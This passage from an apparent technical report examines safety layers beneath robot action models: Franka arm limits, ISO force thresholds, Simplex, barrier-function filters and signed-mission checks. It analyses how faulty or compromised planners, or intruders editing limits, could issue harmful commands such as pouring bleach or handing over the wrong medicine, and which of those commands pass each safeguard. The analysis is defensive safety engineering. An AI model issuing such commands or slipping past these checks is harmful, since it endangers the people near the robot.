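*OpenHelix* reports that the fast policy performed about as well when the planner ran once every 60 steps as when it ran at every step, even when objects moved. To find out why, the team looked for the words closest in meaning to the vector that the planner sends to the fast policy. These were mostly the object, action and spatial relation in the instruction, and the vector barely changed as a block moved across the table. Because the vector mostly restated the instruction, an old one still carried the right goal. A wrong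 instruction, however, would change the part of the vector that the fast policy depends on.

Zhang (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, found something similar in FiS-VLA, whose slow part refreshes a vector that the fast part reuses. Refreshing the vector brought no measurable benefit for up to eight fast steps, because small changes in it hardly altered the movements. This finding applies only to vectors a few steps apart in age, and a vector for another task would differ far more.

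Zhang also tested written subgoals. OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm, and a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model sometimes rewrote OpenVLA's instruction during the task. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, the versions with rewriting succeeded in 43% of attempts overall, compared with 58% for OpenVLA alone. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA alone succeeded in 48 of 100 attempts, and rewriting lowered the success rate by 42 points, to about 6%.

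The rewrites were meant to help, so they resemble a faulty planner's messages more than an adversary's. They lowered success most where only the words identify the task, which is further evidence that an action model doesn't simply ignore its instructions. But Zhang's success rates don't show what the arm did when it failed. It might have stopped short of the object or competently done something else, and the second would matter much more for safety.

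When a rewritten instruction failed, restoring the previous one removed the loss, and the system succeeded in 48 of 100 attempts on the Goal suite, the same as OpenVLA alone. A robot could protect itself against some planner mistakes by keeping the user's original request on board and returning to it when a subgoal doesn't work. But the robot needs a reliable way to detect the failure, and it would not return to the original request if a harmful subgoal succeeded.

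### Defences below the planner

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, reviewed security research on robots of this kind and concluded that an attacker can cause harmful behaviour by manipulating information the robot's model trusts, without tampering with the motors. They found that research on defences concentrates on checking the robot's actions and monitoring it while it runs.

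One such defence is a simpler, verified component below the planner. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) recommends this because a planner can choose an unsafe action even when it perceives the scene correctly. An arrangement called Simplex hands control to a backup controller when the main one may be about to break a safety rule. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) warns against relying on this protection without measuring what gets past it. It notes that studies of such filters rarely report how often the planner proposes something unsafe. If a filter stops 95% of unsafe proposals and the planner makes one a day, about 18 a year still get through.

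### Simulated arms and well-meant requests

Both benchmarks use simulated arms, so researchers can run thousands of dangerous trials without damage or injury. The simulator can record every contact and the exact position of every object. It predicts less reliably how hard a real arm would hit a hand, and the published results do not include injury rates.

A weakness measured in simulation may be larger or smaller on a real robot, by an unknown amount. In *LEASH*, the same models behaved differently on a physical arm. Nobody appears to have published results from the replaced-goal test on a physical robot, although it would need only two harmless objects and a table.

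The results also depend on which models were tested. OpenVLA-OFT learned LIBERO from a small set of tasks, so it could easily memorise one movement per scene. Neither benchmark included the models from Google and Figure, which are trained on far more varied recordings and may follow instructions much more faithfully.

Models that follow instructions more faithfully would probably do better on LIBERO-Plus, and might do better on BeSafe-Bench if their training taught them to avoid hazards. But they would also be more likely to follow a planner's mistaken instructions, and BeSafe-Bench would not measure this added risk because all of its requests are well meant.

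## Speed and force limits beneath the models: a collaborative arm

The action models in the simulated tests had nothing beneath them that could override a movement. On a real arm, a builder can add limits that don't depend on any model, and Google DeepMind recommends putting hardware-specific safety functions like these beneath its own models. The Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed arm that the German company Franka Robotics makes for laboratories, has several such limits. Google ran Gemini Robotics on a pair of Franka arms. Franka publishes its manuals, so outsiders can work out which planner commands such an arm would stop.

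### What the arm monitors

Each safety-rated function on the arm monitors one simple quantity, such as the speed of the elbow, and triggers a stop if that quantity passes a limit. It uses neither the cameras nor the planner's message. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) lists these among the main functions:

| Function | What it monitors | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
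| Speed | How fast the flange (where the tool attaches), elbow, wrist and tool move | The user |
| Position | Whether those points are inside or outside a box in space | The user |
| Standstill | Whether the arm moves when it should be still | Franka |
| Joint position | Whether a joint nears the end of its range or the arm nears itself | Franka |
| Emergency stop | Whether a person has pressed the button | Not applicable |

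Franka rates these functions at Performance Level d, the second highest of five levels in ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. Their design must also ensure that no single fault disables them, which engineers usually achieve with two channels that check each other. Franka puts the probability of a dangerous failure at 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in about 21 million hours. Among 1,000 arms running day and night, that would be one failure every 2.4 years on average. The figure covers only failures of the function itself, and an arm can still hurt someone if the function works but its limit is badly chosen.

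The arm can stop in three ways. A Category 0 stop cuts the motor power and applies the brakes immediately. A Category 1 stop slows the arm with its motors and cuts the power once it is still. A Category 2 stop also slows the arm with its motors, but leaves the power on and monitors that the arm stays still.

All of these take time and distance. If the hand moves at 1 m/s and slows evenly to a stop in 0.2 seconds, it travels another 10 cm. A rule that keeps the hand away from someone's chair therefore has to take effect at least 10 cm before the hand reaches the chair, and Franka leaves that calculation to whoever sets the limits.

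### Who can change the limits

Only a user logged in as a "Safety Operator" can edit the limits, according to Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3*. The operator writes up to 16 rules for ordinary work in a web tool called Watchman and has to validate them before they take effect. A typical rule might stop the arm if the hand moves faster than 0.5 m/s inside a certain box.

A laboratory that runs its own action model normally drives the arm through the Franka Control Interface (FCI), which accepts commands from an outside program. That program doesn't need the Safety Operator's login, so a faulty planner above it cannot raise the speed limit. On Spot, however, the calling program chooses the speed cap.

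However, an intruder with the Administrator's password could change the limits. An Administrator can't edit them directly but can create a Safety Operator account, and that account can edit them.

A more ordinary risk is that nobody has set any limits. Franka Robotics says in one place that the default settings for ordinary work contain no rules, and in another that they hold the arm still whenever either of two safety inputs opens. A builder might connect these inputs to a door switch or a floor scanner. Neither account includes a speed cap or a forbidden area.

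Before version 5.10 of the arm's software, FCI could not control the arm while a speed or position rule was in place, so laboratories using FCI had to do without those rules. Google doesn't say how it configured its Franka arms, so its results don't show what the models would do under such limits.

The limits also cover the gripper less well than the arm. Franka's own gripper is not part of the certified robot, and the Safety Operator has to describe any tool in advance with up to five spheres. If the arm picks up a 30 cm ladle that the spheres don't cover and turns its wrist at 2 radians a second, the tip of the ladle moves at 0.6 m/s. The wrist itself stays almost in place, so the speed rule detects almost none of this motion. Franka tells users to place spheres at the ends of long objects. This is practical in a factory that handles one part all day, but less so in a home, where the planner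 might switch from a ladle to a bread knife within a minute.

### Force without a rated limit

The arm's software can use torque sensors in every joint to estimate contact forces and to stop the arm when it hits something. But Franka Robotics warns in the operating manual for version 5.8 that the reaction to a collision depends on the user's programming and "is not a safety feature". The rated functions in the newer hardware manual don't include a limit on contact force either. Some other collaborative arms, including those from Universal Robots, do have a rated force limit.

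On a Franka arm, the main safety-rated protection against a hard impact is a speed limit. A slower arm hits less hard in a brief bump, but this protection doesn't help if the arm pins someone against a wall, because the arm is then almost still and stays under the limit. Whether the arm keeps pushing depends on software without a safety rating.

### ISO 10218 and how hard a robot may touch a person

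ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the tools, workpieces and barriers. The 2025 revision of Part 1 clarified the requirements for safety functions, sorted robots into two classes and added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. The cybersecurity requirements matter for limiting what a planner can make the robot do, since an intruder who can edit a speed limit can remove it.

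Robots in Class I face lighter requirements, usually Performance Level b, while Class II covers the great majority of industrial robots, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that specialises in machine safety. The revision also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification for collaborative robots. The revised standard describes three ways for a person and a robot to share a space:

- In hand-guided control, the person moves the robot by hand.
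- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but not too hard.

For power and force limiting, ISO/TS 15066 gave limits for each region of the body. The values below come from its 2016 edition, so a builder should check them against the current text.

| Body region | Limit for sustained pressing | Limit for a brief impact |
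|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Face | 65 N | No permitted value |

Google's Franka arms needed 40 N to fit a timing belt, which is well below all of these force limits. The specification also limits pressure, to 120 N per square centimetre on the breastbone for sustained contact. A knife tip with an area of 0.01 cm² reaches that pressure at 1.2 N, so an arm holding a knife can injure someone with a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper.

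To estimate the force of an impact, the specification treats the body region as a mass on a spring. The peak force is

F = v √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R).

Here v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, k is the stiffness of the body region, m_H is the mass of that region and m_R is the effective mass of the robot. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kg and 25,000 N/m. If the arm and its load have an effective mass of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the force at 1 m/s is √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 447 N, well over the 280 N limit. To stay within the limit, the arm has to move slower than 280 / 447 ≈ 0.63 m/s.

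A free hand weighs only about 0.6 kg, so the arm pushes it aside, and the force at 1 m/s is about 206 N. A hand lying flat on a table can't move away, so the calculation uses the arm's full 10 kg. With a hand stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the force at 1 m/s is then 866 N, and the arm has to stay below 0.32 m/s. The right speed limit therefore depends on what is behind the person's hand, which the arm's rated functions can't detect.

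The formula leaves out padding, which lowers the force, and the motors' push, which raises it. Builders normally measure the real force before they let people near the robot.

Part 1 of the standard doesn't apply to healthcare robots, household products or service robots that the public can approach, according to ISO (2025). It therefore doesn't cover a robot that unloads a family's dishwasher, even if that robot uses the same arm as one in a factory.

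### Four planner commands

Suppose a Safety Operator has capped the speed at 0.6 m/s and restricted the arm to below shoulder height, so it can't reach a standing person's face. The planner then sends four harmful commands.

| Planner command | Does it break a rule? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Swing the arm across the bench at 1.5 m/s | Yes, the speed rule | The arm slows down or stops |
| Reach for a cup through the person standing in front of it | No | The arm hits the person at up to 0.6 m/s |
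| Pour a cleaning product into a drinking glass | No | The arm pours it |
| Hand over the wrong medicine | No | The arm hands it over |

The speed rule stops the fast swing whatever caused it, whether a planning error, an intruder or a bug in the action model.

The reach through a person breaks no rule, but the speed cap makes it less dangerous. At 0.6 m/s the arm would hit the person's chest with about 270 N, just inside the limit for a brief impact. A builder could prevent the contact by connecting a floor scanner to a safety input that stops the arm whenever someone is near, but then the arm could never hand anyone a cup. There is usually some risk of contact when a robot works within reach of people.

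The last two commands pass because they are slow movements within the permitted space. In the notation for reachable behaviour, the rules are a filter F whose settings the planner can't choose. It removes every fast movement and every movement outside the box. Pouring bleach and pouring milk are nearly the same movement, so no limit on speed, position or force can allow one and block the other.

Franka's hardware manual lists handling liquids, working near children and caring for the elderly as misuse of the arm. These are instructions to the buyer, and the arm has no function that enforces them.

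A builder can sometimes turn a rule about objects into a rule about places. If the cleaning products are always kept in one cupboard, a position rule can keep the arm out of it, whatever the planner sends. This is probably the strongest protection that the rated functions offer against the third command, but it doesn't cover a bottle of bleach left on the counter.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

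Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software without endangering the machine. In Simplex, a complex controller that may contain errors normally runs the machine. A simple backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe when starting from any state within a known region. A small decision program checks the machine's state at short intervals and switches to the backup before the machine can leave that region.

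The decision program has to switch controllers while there is still room to stop. In the *ShieldVLA* example, the hand moves towards a glass at 0.5 m/s and needs 6.25 cm to stop. If the program checks every 0.05 seconds, the hand may travel another 2.5 cm before the next check. The program therefore has to switch if the glass is less than about 9 cm away, even if the complex controller was about to stop by itself.

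In a robot with a learned planner and action model, the two together are the complex controller. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the decision program, which can both be short, and not the learned models, which are too large for present verification methods. Franka's speed rule is close to a minimal Simplex, with a stop as the backup.

However, the backup can protect only against dangers that the decision program can measure. A program that measures only distances would switch to the backup in time to save the glass, but it would not switch while the arm poured bleach into the glass. A stop could also cause the accident it was supposed to prevent if the arm is holding something, such as a pan of hot oil. By default, Franka's arm cuts the power to its gripper in a Category 1 stop, and the company warns that objects may fall when the gripper loses power.

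### Safety filters beneath action models

A safety filter changes the model's movement as little as possible instead of taking over. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a simple example. At each step, the filter chooses the command u closest to the model's command u_model:

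minimise |u − u_model|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Under this condition, h can shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its size, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. With α = 2 per second and the hand 10 cm from a glass, the hand can approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. If the model commands 0.5 m/s straight at the glass, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s, but it doesn't change a command to move past the glass at 0.5 m/s.

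In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) put a filter of this type beneath π0.5, the action model that also appeared in *BeSafe-Bench*. The filter builds h from live camera or depth data by solving Poisson's equation in the space around the robot. The resulting function is smooth, zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive between obstacles. The filter computes h finely around the task and more coarsely elsewhere, which keeps the calculation fast enough for a moving robot. It protects the whole arm and treats any object in the gripper as an extension of the last link, so it covers the ladle that Franka's five spheres would miss.

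Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with obstacles in the arm's way. π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of runs without the filter and 91.2% with it. The model also completed more of its tasks with the filter, and it needed no retraining. They also ran the filter on a real Franka Research 3 among moving obstacles, with people getting in the way.

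A filter that restricts a robot can raise its success rate on this benchmark because a collision often ruins the task. In an example from *VLSA*, which describes an earlier filter called AEGIS, the instruction was to put a bowl on top of a cabinet. The unfiltered model hit an obstacle and failed, while the filtered one went around it and succeeded. With AEGIS, the arm also finished in fewer steps than with the comparison methods, because it spent less time stuck against obstacles.

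Other teams have found that a filter's results depend on how it intervenes. A filter that only pushes the arm away from an obstacle can leave it in a position absent from the action model's training data. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) improved on AEGIS in both safety and task success by guiding the arm back towards its task after each detour. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier condition earlier, while the model is still turning noise into movements. It avoided collisions in 82.81% of runs and completed the task in 81.62%.

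These results, mostly from simulation, support using filters, but the filters are still far from a safety rating. With the best one, the arm collided with something in 8.8% of runs, though the benchmark was designed to provoke collisions and the rate in an ordinary kitchen could be much lower. The filter also needs an accurate picture of the room. If a sensor misses a hand behind a cereal box, the filter won't stop the arm from hitting it. Franka's speed rule would still limit the force of that impact because it depends only on the arm's own motion, so a sensible builder would use both the filter and the speed rule.

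A filter like Wilkinson and colleagues' should stop the second of the four commands, the reach through a person, if it detects the person. It would not stop the third or fourth. The arm has to keep the bottle clear of the glass while it pours, and the filter would help with that.

### Safe movement and authorised movement

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes safe movements from authorised ones. A movement is safe if it satisfies a physical rule in the robot's current state, and authorised if the user's request permits it in that state and at that time. A robot that hands over the wrong medicine may move as gently as it would with the right one, but the movement isn't authorised because nobody asked for it. Carrying the right medicine to the right nurse at a dangerous speed is authorised but not safe.

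In one example, a hospital robot is supposed to take a package from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. If the planner changes the destination to Station 103, the robot can drive there without touching anyone or breaking a speed limit, so checks on collisions and speed would not detect the change.

Chepuri and Srivastava's system adds a second check. Before the robot starts, the operator approves a structured mission and signs it cryptographically. The mission states which robot may act, which objects it may handle, where it may go and until when. A fixed program compares every proposed action with the mission, and a separate program checks that the action is safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks. The planner can propose any action but can't change the mission. In trials that Chepuri and Srivastava call preliminary, the mission check rejected every unauthorised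 action that two language models proposed.

The person who wants the work done signs the mission, so a compromised planner can't forge the signature. A signature on each message would be valid even on a faulty planner's messages. The check against the mission would stop the fourth command if the planner asked for a package that isn't in the mission, and the third if the mission permitted only milk.

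The check works less well if the planner or the robot's vision misidentifies the object. If the mission permits milk and the robot has labelled the bleach as milk, the program allows the proposed action because it matches the mission. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that the cryptography doesn't cover errors in recognising objects or rooms. A barcode on every medicine package would solve much of this problem in a hospital, but few things in a kitchen drawer have a reliable label.

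The check is also useful only when the signed request is narrow. "Bring package 1 to Station 101 before 14:30" is easy to turn into a list of permitted actions, but "Tidy the living room" could permit actions on almost any object in almost any place, so the check would reject very little.

### Stopping a robot that can fall

Franka's arm stands on a fixed base and its joints lock when it loses power, so cutting the power usually leaves it roughly where it was, though Franka warns that it may sink a few centimetres. A walking humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so it falls if a stop cuts the power.

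A falling humanoid can do far more damage than a slow arm. NVIDIA's humanoid design for researchers weighs 68 kg. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases up to 68 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 600 joules. A 10 kg arm moving at 0.6 m/s has 1.8 joules of kinetic energy, less than 1/300 as much.

None of the arm's three stops works well on a humanoid. A Category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the robot falls. A Category 1 stop cuts power once the robot is still, so it falls a moment later. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on, but a standing humanoid is never quite still because it keeps making small corrections to stay balanced. The robot would need to reach a posture that is stable without power, such as sitting or kneeling, before its motors switch off. Spot, a four-legged robot, can already try to sit down first.

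The software that keeps the robot balanced therefore has to work during the stop. On Figure's Helix 02, a learned network called System 0 balances the robot. A certified stop for such a robot would either depend on that network or need a second balance controller that engineers can verify, much like the backup in Simplex.

No published ISO standard covers this problem yet. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots that move around, and that the standard for driverless factory trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that could become unstable without power. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation among the committee's members. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid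 Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which takes part in the drafting. That would put publication in mid-2028.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A planned second part will cover how companies install such robots. For humanoids in homes, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Figure was already testing its robots in 30 family homes in 2026.
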